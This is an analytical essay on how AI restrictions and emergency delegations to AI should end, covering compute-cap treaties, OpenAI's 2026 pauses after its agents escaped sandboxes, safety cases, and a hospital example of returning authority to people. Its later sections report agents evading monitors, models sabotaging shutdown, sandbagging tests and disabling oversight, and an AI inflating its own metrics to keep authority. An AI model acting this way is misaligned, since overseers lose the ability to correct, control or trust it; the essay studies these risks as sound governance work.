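Most proposals limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations developers use to create a model, because officials can count computer chips more easily than they can measure capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require officials to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model.

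Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would after five years produce a model that would have taken 243 times as many operations at the start. After a little over four years, a run just below 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could match what a run at the limit produces today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold.

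To keep the limit equally strict, officials would have to lower it by two-thirds every year, eventually to the level of ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues would rather slow this decline by banning research that makes training more efficient, although they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". A technical body would also test permitted models and revise the limits if the models proved more capable than expected.

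Training compute only roughly predicts capability, which only roughly predicts danger. When Germany replaced its COVID-19 case threshold, officials could work out how many hospital admissions the old threshold had once corresponded to. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI because nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous system would need.

### How earlier treaties end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute, some weaker states do not join, and no signatory can switch off another's chips. The cap rises when a relaxation condition is met, and the agreement ends when a termination condition is met. Finke accepts that a cap would not stop AI progress, since algorithms and training data would keep improving.

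Finke looked for models in earlier treaties on weapons and the environment.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to withdraw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Three months | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
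| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has withdrawn |
| Vienna Convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 (ozone layer) | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has withdrawn |
| START, 1991 (nuclear arms) | 15 years, extendable by five | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
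| New START, 2010 (nuclear arms) | 10 years, extendable by up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States has withdrawn twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year | Nobody has withdrawn, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |

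The table corrects two errors in Finke's survey, which gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months and the Washington treaty's duration as 24 years.

None of these treaties specifies the conditions that would make it unnecessary. They set expiry dates, or they let a state withdraw when it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. A state can use that clause while the original danger is as serious as ever, or when circumstances have changed, as President George W. Bush did when he withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argued that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that the treaty hindered defences against a newer danger, missiles from terrorists or rogue states.

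The drafters probably saw no need for such a condition. Hardly anyone expects to want biological weapons again, even if they became safe, whereas most people who would restrict AI hope to have its benefits eventually. In 1986, Congress came closer to what an AI agreement needs when it listed the reforms that would end its sanctions on South Africa. But those reforms were acts that anyone could observe, and nobody has a similar list for AI safety.

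### Finke's four tests

Finke grades seven kinds of condition against four tests. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the risk has fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to meet it only on paper. It is verifiable if all the signatories would agree on whether the facts satisfy it. It preserves sovereignty if it leaves each state a plausible way out, since a state that feels trapped may cheat. It has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully.

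| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
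| Conditions left for later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted intrusive inspections they would normally have refused. It also assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI, so keeping a restriction too long would be costly.

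The best condition on that ranking is progress in preparedness, which covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to withstand its effects. But Finke recommends no specific measure of preparedness, so the high grade for accuracy applies to an ideal. Someone still has to turn that ideal into a test, and the attempts so far show that this is hard.

One option is to ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement. The agreement would end once it no longer changed their estimate much. (Finke's text states this condition backwards.) Governments might not accept the answer, because they could weigh unemployment against extinction differently or be more cautious than the experts. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of narrower problems. It might require a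 mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, but many developers think such proofs are out of reach.

A test of resistance to misuse is more practical, but a system can pass it with safeguards that later fail. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for raising the cap, governments would have raised it just before the public got past the safeguards.

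One possible end condition is the creation of a global AI project run jointly by governments, which would let developers stop racing each other and spend more on safety. It would be easy to see whether such a project existed, but its existence would not make AI safe. The project would still have to decide when to slow down and when to continue. If the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the restrictions in force by refusing to join.

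### Why a year without accidents proves little

Counting incidents is appealing because anyone can understand the result. Finke grades this condition medium for accuracy and high for verifiability, but both grades seem too high.

A restriction on AI development leaves existing systems in use, so any incidents would come from systems the restriction permits. Relaxing it would permit stronger systems. Three years without a serious incident would support the claim that permitted systems cause no more than about one a year, but not the same claim about stronger systems. If no permitted system could break out of a secure testing environment even if it tried, ten years without a breakout would give no evidence about whether a stronger system would try, or whether the environment would hold it.

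Passing tests designed for less capable models can also be poor evidence of how a new kind of system will behave. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company's existing evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour that staff noticed only when they used the model internally. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

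Incidents are also hard to count. Finke notes that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, about one a day, and attributed 211 of them to malicious people. If incidents kept arriving independently at that rate, a rule requiring 14 days without an incident would take an average of nearly 4,000 years to meet. A usable rule would have to count only serious incidents, and the parties would argue about which incidents qualified.

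People could also manipulate the incident count. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose. Companies that wanted the restrictions to end would have a reason not to look for incidents or report them.

An incident is much more informative than the absence of one, though. If developers can't control a restricted system, they should not build a stronger one. It therefore makes sense to keep a limit in place after a serious incident, but a lack of incidents isn't enough reason to relax it.

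### What happens if governments can't agree

Finke recommends an agreement that combines several end conditions. It would end after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories couldn't agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

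The idea of leaving the conditions for later comes from the Vienna Convention, whose signatories agreed to study the ozone layer two years before they accepted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would instead begin the restrictions immediately and have researchers work out how to lift them while they were in force, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

This is sensible, but the expiry date favors any state that wants to resume development. Because the signatories would have to agree to an extension, such a state could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke also expects that developers who were confident it would lapse would use the last months to prepare for larger projects. One variation would let a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase, so a single state could not block it.

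By contrast, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration, and amending it requires consensus on an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China. The signatories would review the agreement every three years, but a review would not end it. If the two governments disagreed about whether AI had become safe, the restrictions would continue.

They suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, which spell out in more detail the "justified confidence" that Barnett and Scher wanted before a halt could end. Researchers would need a track record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work on superintelligent systems. Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems would have to be in place, along with a cautious,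 globally monitored project to continue development. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

The draft's article on duration includes none of these conditions. The draft is stricter about the use of force, requiring a country that sabotages or bombs a forbidden AI project to publish its conditions for stopping and commit to stopping when they are met. The years-long record also has a weakness, because researchers would have to build it on systems below the limit. Solving problems is better evidence than avoiding accidents, but the solutions could still fail on stronger systems.

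The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which tens of thousands of people have signed since October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. The other proposals do not require public support. Public support is easier to measure than safety, but the public could support a dangerous project or oppose a safe one. The statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how large a majority makes a consensus.

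| Proposal | Condition for relaxing or lifting the limits | Who decides | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Conditions that a new organisation proposes within five years | The signatories | The agreement ends |
| Scher and colleagues | Proven alignment methods, expert consensus, controls on misuse, a monitored global project | The executive council, at first the United States and China | The limits continue |
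| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | The ban continues |

Sunset clauses normally protect people from officials who want to keep emergency powers too long, but in an AI agreement one would help whoever most wants to build the restricted systems. If governments feared AI as much as nuclear war, as Finke assumes, letting the limits lapse because of a deadlock would be odd. Finke could reply that they might not sign an agreement without an end date, and that an unlimited treaty gives Washington and Beijing a veto even over safe development. One compromise would be to leave the cap unchanged when the signatories disagree. If research continued at its recent rate, the same cap would still allow more capable systems every year.

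The notice period involves a similar trade-off. Finke proposes four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took, so that signatories would have time to respond if a state outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, so that inspectors can remove or disable the departing country's chips. A year could be too long to wait before responding to a rival, but four months could be too short to dismantle a country's AI industry. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so even a four-month notice period would use up more than half of that lead.

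### The company pauses of 2026

Companies can pause without a treaty. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses that followed. OpenAI's upcoming Astra model had also shown signs of reaching the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, which added to the urgency.

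| What OpenAI stopped | Stated condition or length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July: running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | Each task had to meet new security standards | Some tasks resumed; many were still on hold on 18 August |
| Summer: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
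| August: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | "More evidence of alignment" | Started on 28 August |
| September: training its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October |

OpenAI decided in every case whether it could resume. It reported the two-week pause afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether it had set the length in advance or ended the pause when the security work was finished. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

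The task-by-task pause had the clearest end condition. Staff could check whether a task ran in a sufficiently isolated environment, and they moved safety research into such environments first. CISA handled compromised servers similarly after the Exchange attack, when each agency could repair its own machines and confirm the result. But passing the check shows only that a task meets the standard, and the standard may be too weak.

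The condition for the largest training run was much vaguer. OpenAI planned smaller runs and evaluations to produce the evidence, but its August announcement set no score or other threshold. It started the run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The results may have been convincing, but outsiders could not have predicted from the announcement which results would be enough.

OpenAI also had strong reasons to resume. It said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts estimated that the computing power used to investigate the July attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. Such pressure gives others less reason to rely on a company's judgment, even if that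 judgment is honest.

The August measures didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

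That pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This was a serious test and gives better evidence than 11 days without an incident would have. But it shows only what those agents could find in that time, and a route that is not trivial to exploit may still be dangerous.

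OpenAI published its account of the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. A day earlier, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An incident count made before the search that found this activity would have been far too low.

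OpenAI has a clearer rule for stopping. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI could apply the same principle to resuming, and keep a system paused until someone has shown that it is safe to continue.

### Requiring a safety case

One proposed condition for lifting restrictions is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a possible US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. The project would halt at defined levels of risk, and its developers would have to present a safety case before each new stage. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from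 Congress, could refuse permission to proceed. At each checkpoint, a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote about moving to the next stage of development, but the same requirement could apply to resuming after a pause. The developer would bear the burden of proof. If it couldn't explain why the system was now safe, the pause would continue, even if nothing had gone wrong in the meantime.

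After the September escape, for example, OpenAI could have been required to show that its agents had no known way to reach the internet, that its monitors would catch an agent trying to hide, and that independent testers had confirmed both claims. The company addresses the first two in its account, although it reports only that no easy hidden route turned up. The missing confirmation matters most, because a company that writes its own safety case can miss a flaw for the same reason it missed that flaw in the system.

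A safety case can still be wrong, because it might leave out a danger nobody has thought of or rely on tests run only in conditions where the system behaves well. The proposal also depends on risk levels that companies have struggled to define. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, xAI was the only company in 2025 to name the tests it would use for dangerous capabilities, but it hadn't decided which scores would trigger a response. If nobody has specified what level of danger started the pause, a board can't easily decide when the danger has fallen far enough to end it.

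### A national emergency that covers AI

The United States already has a national emergency that covers AI. President Biden declared it on 9 August 2023 in Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Federal Register, 2023). The order directs the Treasury to ban some American investments in foreign companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and to require notice of others. It applies to "countries of concern", in practice China, and doesn't limit AI development in the United States.

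The order doesn't define an end state or the conditions for reaching one, though its section on reporting to Congress allows for an end by mentioning "final reports". The Treasury must review its regulations within a year and periodically after that, and it may add or remove technologies. It must also report to the president at least once a year on how well the measures work, and may recommend changes.

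Biden renewed the emergency once and Trump has renewed it twice. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* notices, from 2024 to August 2026, describe the threat in the same words. In the latest notice, Trump justifies another year on the ground that countries of concern have long-term strategies for advancing these technologies and "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" American investment. The second part of that phrase could still apply to a country that had stopped exploiting American investment.

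Biden could have given this emergency a more specific end condition. The annual reports already have to cover, as far as practicable, how far the countries of concern have advanced and what American investors are doing, so he could have named the findings that would justify lifting the restrictions, or required the Treasury to propose some in its first report. As the order stands, the Treasury could take AI off the list and the emergency would continue for the other technologies.

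## Designing triggers that return authority from AI systems to people

Ending a delegation to AI means taking decisions back from a system that is already running, whereas a limit on AI development stops people from building one. A termination trigger would return those decisions to people automatically once a measurement showed that they could manage without the delegation. Nobody appears to have tested such a trigger on an AI system, so the case for any particular design rests on reasoning and on evidence from other fields, such as aviation, railways and disaster law.

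### What the trigger has to do

The trigger should take effect automatically because people often fail to use a stop that is available to them. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) notes that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, and in 340 of those somebody could have stopped it but did not. These counts are rough because two language models did the first coding, and Perez changed five of the 24 mostly difficult cases he rechecked where the models had agreed.

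The trigger should also depend on a fact that people can recognise under pressure. Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, argues for writing such facts into American law on financial emergencies. The current statute lets the Federal Reserve make emergency loans in "unusual and exigent" circumstances but defines neither word. In 2008 the Federal Reserve used this power to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG and took a 79.9 per cent stake in the company, without clear authority to own shares. Menon thinks courts are too slow to correct such decisions during a crisis, so Congress should define the trigger, scope and duration of each power in advance. He expects clear rules to also make officials bolder, because they would not have to guess whether a judge would later overrule them. An engineer who takes over a hospital network from an AI system at night needs the same certainty about who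 is in charge.

The two statutes Menon uses as models are less precise than his argument suggests. The Stafford Act lists hurricanes, earthquakes and other catastrophes, but the president still judges whether the damage is severe enough to warrant federal disaster relief. The Defense Production Act is more useful. Before controlling the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that the country cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the market enough to cause appreciable hardship. This last finding is close to a capacity condition, because it depends on whether ordinary arrangements can cope.

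Both statutes show how a power starts, and Menon says little about how one should end. If the president had to repeat the four findings every few months, the findings would also limit how long the power lasted. Menon accepts that precise triggers give officials somewhat less flexibility. With an end condition, an agency may therefore lose a power it still needs for a reason nobody foresaw.

### The hospital network in numbers

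The hospital group hit by ransomware can illustrate how a capacity condition would work. All the figures are invented. Suppose its security software raises 400 alerts a day, many of them false. Ten analysts are on duty each day, and each can investigate 25 alerts properly, or about one every 19 minutes. The load is the number of alerts divided by the number the analysts can handle:

Load = 400 / (10 × 25) = 1.6

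At that load, 150 alerts a day go uninvestigated, and more than 1,000 are waiting after a week. The board therefore lets an AI system disconnect parts of the network without approval. This permission ends once the load has stayed below 0.8 for 28 days.

The threshold is below 1 because alerts arrive unevenly, so analysts need spare time. In the simplest queue model, with one analyst, the average number of unfinished cases is the load divided by one minus the load. That is 4 cases at a load of 0.8 and 19 at 0.95. At a load of 1, the queue grows without limit. A team sharing one queue would do better, but its delays would also rise steeply near full load. If the board allows a delegation to start only when the load exceeds 1, the gap between 1 and 0.8 also provides hysteresis, so small changes in load do not switch authority back and forth.

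With 400 alerts a day, 20 analysts would have a load of exactly 0.8, so the hospital needs 21, which brings the load down to 0.76. If each analyst works five days a week, the hospital must employ about 30. The delegation then ends even if the attacks continue exactly as before.

A date or a threshold for the hazard would give different results.

| End condition | Rule for the hospital | If attacks continue and the hospital hires nobody | If attacks continue and the hospital has 21 analysts |
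|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Ends after 90 days | Ends on day 90 with a load of 1.6 | Ends on day 90, even if the analysts were ready on day 40 |
| Hazard threshold | Ends when alerts stay below 200 a day for 28 days | Continues | Continues, although people could cope |
| Capacity condition | Ends when the load stays below 0.8 for 28 days | Continues | Ends after 28 days |

A date is the easiest of the three to verify, but it would score badly for accuracy on Finke's tests. The hazard threshold of 200 alerts a day is what ten analysts can handle at a load of 0.8, so it works only while the staff stays the same. If five of them left, a fall to 199 alerts a day would return authority to a team with a load of about 1.6. The capacity condition adjusts to staffing. It also avoids the fault in Extended Benefits, because it compares alerts with staff rather than with last year's alerts, so a long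 wave of attacks cannot raise the baseline.

Whether the load "stays below" 0.8 depends on the period over which it is calculated. With 21 analysts, the load reaches 0.8 on any day with 420 alerts. If alerts arrive independently at an average of 400 a day, that will happen by chance on about one day in six. A rule requiring 28 good days in a row would then take an average of about two and a half years to meet. If the hospital averaged the load over each week and required four good weeks, it would have about a 98 per cent chance of passing at the first attempt. Bursts of alerts would change these figures.

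### When the AI system affects the measurement

The count may be low only because the AI system is suppressing incidents. If the system handled 350 of the 400 daily alerts and passed 50 to ten analysts, their load would appear to be 0.2, but they would face all 400 alerts on the day they regained control. The rule therefore has to count alerts before the AI system handles them. Even that count may be too low, because the system may remove intruders before they set off further alerts. The hospital would have to run without the system for a while to find out how many alerts the analysts would face.

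Perez describes a related problem, so far only predicted, with records of AI misbehaviour. A more capable system may be better at judging which attempts to gain power people would detect, and may make only those they would miss. Fewer recorded incidents would then mean that the risk had become harder to see.

If the AI system also produces the measurements, it influences how long its own authority lasts. With 21 analysts, a 5 per cent increase in recorded alerts, from 400 a day to 420, would keep the delegation going. A software update could cause this without any intention to hold on to power, by making the detector slightly more sensitive or recording one event as two alerts. A supplier that is paid for as long as the delegation lasts would have little reason to correct the error. An undercount would return authority before the analysts were ready.

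More capable systems might also distort the record deliberately. Perez cites experiments in which models secretly disabled their oversight and denied it, and others in which models failed capability tests on purpose. During OpenAI's July evaluation, agents tried to evade the program scoring them. Researchers designed many of the experiments to provoke such behaviour, so the results don't establish how common it would be in a hospital. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and recommends very high standards of evidence. Perez replies that a high standard offers little protection if the system can obscure the evidence.

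The threat may also grow as AI improves. If attackers used AI to double the alerts to 800 a day, the load on 21 analysts would rise to 1.5, and the hospital would need 41 analysts. Two more doublings would raise that to 81 and then 161, and no hospital could keep hiring at that rate.

The defenders' own tools may contribute to this growth, because a system that can find a flaw for a hospital to repair can also find it for an intruder. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, while the public version, Fable 5, had filters that sent cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US government, citing a demonstrated way around the filters, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both. Perez recounts that the company could not sort users by nationality,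 so it withdrew the models from everyone. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models had similar abilities. The episode shows how similar defensive and offensive tools may be, though it doesn't show that criminals gained anything.

Better tools could also reduce the load by helping hospitals repair flaws before anyone exploits them. It is unclear which effect will be larger. A capacity condition alone is therefore not enough. If attacks grow faster than staffing, it could leave the AI system in charge indefinitely.

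### Safeguards and what they cost

The first safeguard is to measure the load independently of the AI system. The hospital could install sensors from a second supplier, store their records where the AI system cannot change them, and have an outside auditor calculate the load every week. A weekly calculation would avoid a gap in the law on Australia's COVIDSafe app, which set no deadline for the minister to consider ending it. But a second monitoring system costs money and gives intruders another product to attack. The two sets of readings will also differ sometimes, so the board should decide beforehand to use the independent count when they do.

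The auditor must check how well analysts handle alerts as well as how many they close. In 2014, operators at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas received high-pressure alarms but attributed them to a familiar, harmless problem. A toxic gas leak killed four workers. In the hospital, tired analysts could bring the load below 0.8 by dismissing every alert quickly. The auditor could test for this by planting simulated attacks among the real alerts. If the analysts caught all of 60 randomly chosen attacks, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that they miss no more than 5 per cent of attacks of that kind, though real attackers may use methods the auditor did not think of.

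A trial period under human control gives better evidence than either count. In a group of eight hospitals, analysts could run one hospital's network for two weeks while the AI system there recorded what it would have done but could not act. The group would then repeat the trial at other hospitals, including during busy weeks. Regulators already require something similar before an aircraft returns to service. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it flew again. The hospital group would likewise require evidence that its people and procedures work before returning control to the analysts.

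A trial may let through some attacks that the AI system would have blocked. The results may also be too favourable, because the AI system would still be protecting the other seven hospitals, and an attack it stopped there could not spread to the one under human control. A larger trial would give better evidence but put more patients at risk.

The board should also set a maximum term, such as 180 days, after which the delegation ends whatever the load. Perez discusses proposals to build a similar limit into computer chips, which would stop working unless someone periodically renewed their authorisation. He points out that this only helps if the right people decide on renewal and have good evidence. Renewing the delegation should require the auditor's figures, a new vote and an explanation of why the hospital has not built the capacity to take over.

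The effect of an expiry clause depends on which measure expires. When a delegation to an AI system lapses, people regain control. Perez also recommends that emergency orders to halt AI activity lapse after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. The AI system could then resume work, as with a lapsed limit on AI development. A drafter who copied an expiry clause from one kind of measure into the other could therefore give authority to the AI system instead of to people.

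Finally, the hospital can return authority in stages. Suppose 150 of the 400 daily alerts concern systems that doctors use directly, where a mistaken disconnection does the most harm. The ten existing analysts could handle those alone at a load of 0.6, so the board could return authority over them once the analysts had passed a trial. The AI system would keep the other 250 alerts until the hospital had hired more people. People would regain some authority much sooner this way, but staff would have to remember during an attack which systems they control, and one intrusion may affect both groups of systems.

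Returning authority in stages also helps reveal what people have come to depend on. In July 2013 firefighters put out a fire on an oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and left its engine off, as railway instructions directed. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, and leaving the engine off cut their air supply. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it switched off an AI system without realizing that the system also did a routine task, such as blocking stolen passwords. Returning one function at a time would limit the harm from such an oversight.

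### Who can take the authority back

When a trigger's condition is met, something has to remove the AI system's power to act, because an instruction to stop isn't enough. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, covering thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so they could finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the command to allow shutdown was in their standing instructions. In another study, which used realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16 per cent. AI systems can also give up control when they shouldn't. One agent shut itself down and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

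The safer method is to cancel the passwords and digital keys that let the AI system's software control the network equipment. The software then cannot disconnect anything, whatever the model produces. The cancellation mechanism should be outside the AI system's control and should verify who is giving the order. It must also deal with unfinished work, because commands already sent may still take effect. At handover, the analysts need a list of every disconnected ward and every task still scheduled.

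Cancelling credentials may need cooperation from several companies, since different ones might run the model, the servers and the network equipment. Perez found 35 incidents involving agents in which a stop was possible in principle but the means or the legal authority was missing. The missing element was technical in 30 of them. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and the rest were mostly vehicles and robots, so this is weak evidence about hospital networks. It is still a good reason to test the cancellation before the delegation begins.

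Existing law offers little help. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop, or to be able to stop, a system or service. The EU's AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The organisation makes that judgement itself, using the supplier's instructions. The duty also applies only when the AI system itself presents a risk, so a safe and effective system could keep its emergency authority for years after people were able to take over.

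The main US order on the subject doesn't fill the gap. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in June 2026. According to Perez, it assigns several officials tasks in defending federal systems but names no leader, and it asks them to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to powerful models. He reports no end date for this work and no test for when it is finished. The only period he mentions is the early access of up to 30 days before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners. Perez was studying who may stop AI systems, so he may have omitted an end date that the order contains. Executive orders normally remain in force until a president changes or revokes them, unless they provide otherwise. A federal agency that gave an AI system emergency control of its network should therefore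 write its own end condition into the delegation.

Some proposals make an AI system's authority revocable without saying what should trigger revocation. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that AI systems operate through companies owned by a human-controlled holding company, with legal powers that people could withdraw. This makes it clearer who can withdraw the powers, but the owners would still need a rule that obliges them to do so, especially while the AI system was making them money.

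### If people never catch up

The hospital may never hire the extra analysts. As long as the AI system is in charge, the board saves eleven salaries for every shift and can blame the continuing attacks. A capacity condition would reward the board for failing to prepare. The board could include a hiring schedule in the delegation and reduce the AI system's powers each time the hospital missed a target. These reductions would hurt patients if the hospital could not find qualified staff, so the outside auditor should distinguish a shortage of applicants from a refusal to pay.

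The hospital could also raise the number of alerts each analyst can handle. If better software let each analyst investigate 40 a day, 13 analysts could do the work of 21. But if that software were another AI system that recommended an answer to every alert, the analysts might just approve its recommendations, so the auditor should test them with some deliberately wrong ones. If they fail this test, 40 a day should not count as human capacity.

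Speed is a harder problem because malicious software can spread through a network in minutes. The load measures only how many alerts people can handle in a day, and even 100 analysts would be too slow if each decision took 19 minutes. The hospital can let software isolate a single computer immediately and leave longer or wider disconnections to people. It must then decide what happens if no analyst responds. An office computer can stay isolated overnight, but a monitor that shows nurses a patient's heart rate may need to reconnect.

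Some authority may never return to people, and that can be acceptable. Chemical plants use automatic shutdown systems, and some certified flight controls can override a pilot. These are permanent safety devices with fixed functions and ordinary rules for testing and maintenance. If a hospital will always need to isolate infected computers automatically, it should approve that function on the same basis, then end the wider emergency delegation. People could still take back decisions about closing a ward's network, because they have time to call the ward first.

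### Expiry at a dangerous moment

The maximum term could run out during an attack. Schwab, in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, makes a similar objection to the laws restricting governors' emergency powers that fifteen American states passed after the pandemic. Some of the time limits are as short as ten days. Schwab imagines tornadoes in Kentucky that destroy whole districts and breach a dam. The governor's disaster orders expire after thirty days unless the state's part-time legislature extends them. If it does not meet in time, the response could stall while people still need help.

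Schwab is a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, so he has seen these limits from the governor's side. He would replace arbitrary cut-offs with automatic emergency sessions of the legislature, fuller reports, and a power to change particular orders without ending the whole response. Automatic sessions address the risk that legislators never meet, but they don't guarantee a real review. The record of sunset clauses suggests that legislators could meet and approve everything.

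His objection is weaker for AI delegation than for governors. The whole state elects a governor, which is a reason to trust him with the decision, but an AI system has no such mandate. When a governor's power expires, there may be nobody else who can legally act, whereas the hospital's analysts can act as soon as the delegation ends. But they might be overloaded, and at a load of 1.6 they would fall further behind every day.

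The hospital can adapt Schwab's proposal by scheduling a board meeting two weeks before the delegation expires. The board would receive the auditor's figures and could extend particular powers without renewing them all. If it failed to meet, the whole delegation would end on time. A named official could postpone the end once, for up to 72 hours, if the independent sensors showed an attack in progress. The AI system's own warnings would not be enough. Attackers who had learned to fool the system could still launch a noisy attack to keep it in charge, so the official should be able to refuse the postponement.

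Attackers who know the expiry date also know when the defence may be weakest. The hospital group could reduce this risk by returning authority to its eight hospitals on different days and keeping the exact order secret. Analysts from the other hospitals could help at each handover, and the group could postpone the next handover if one went badly. The last hospital would still have to regain its authority by the end of the maximum term.
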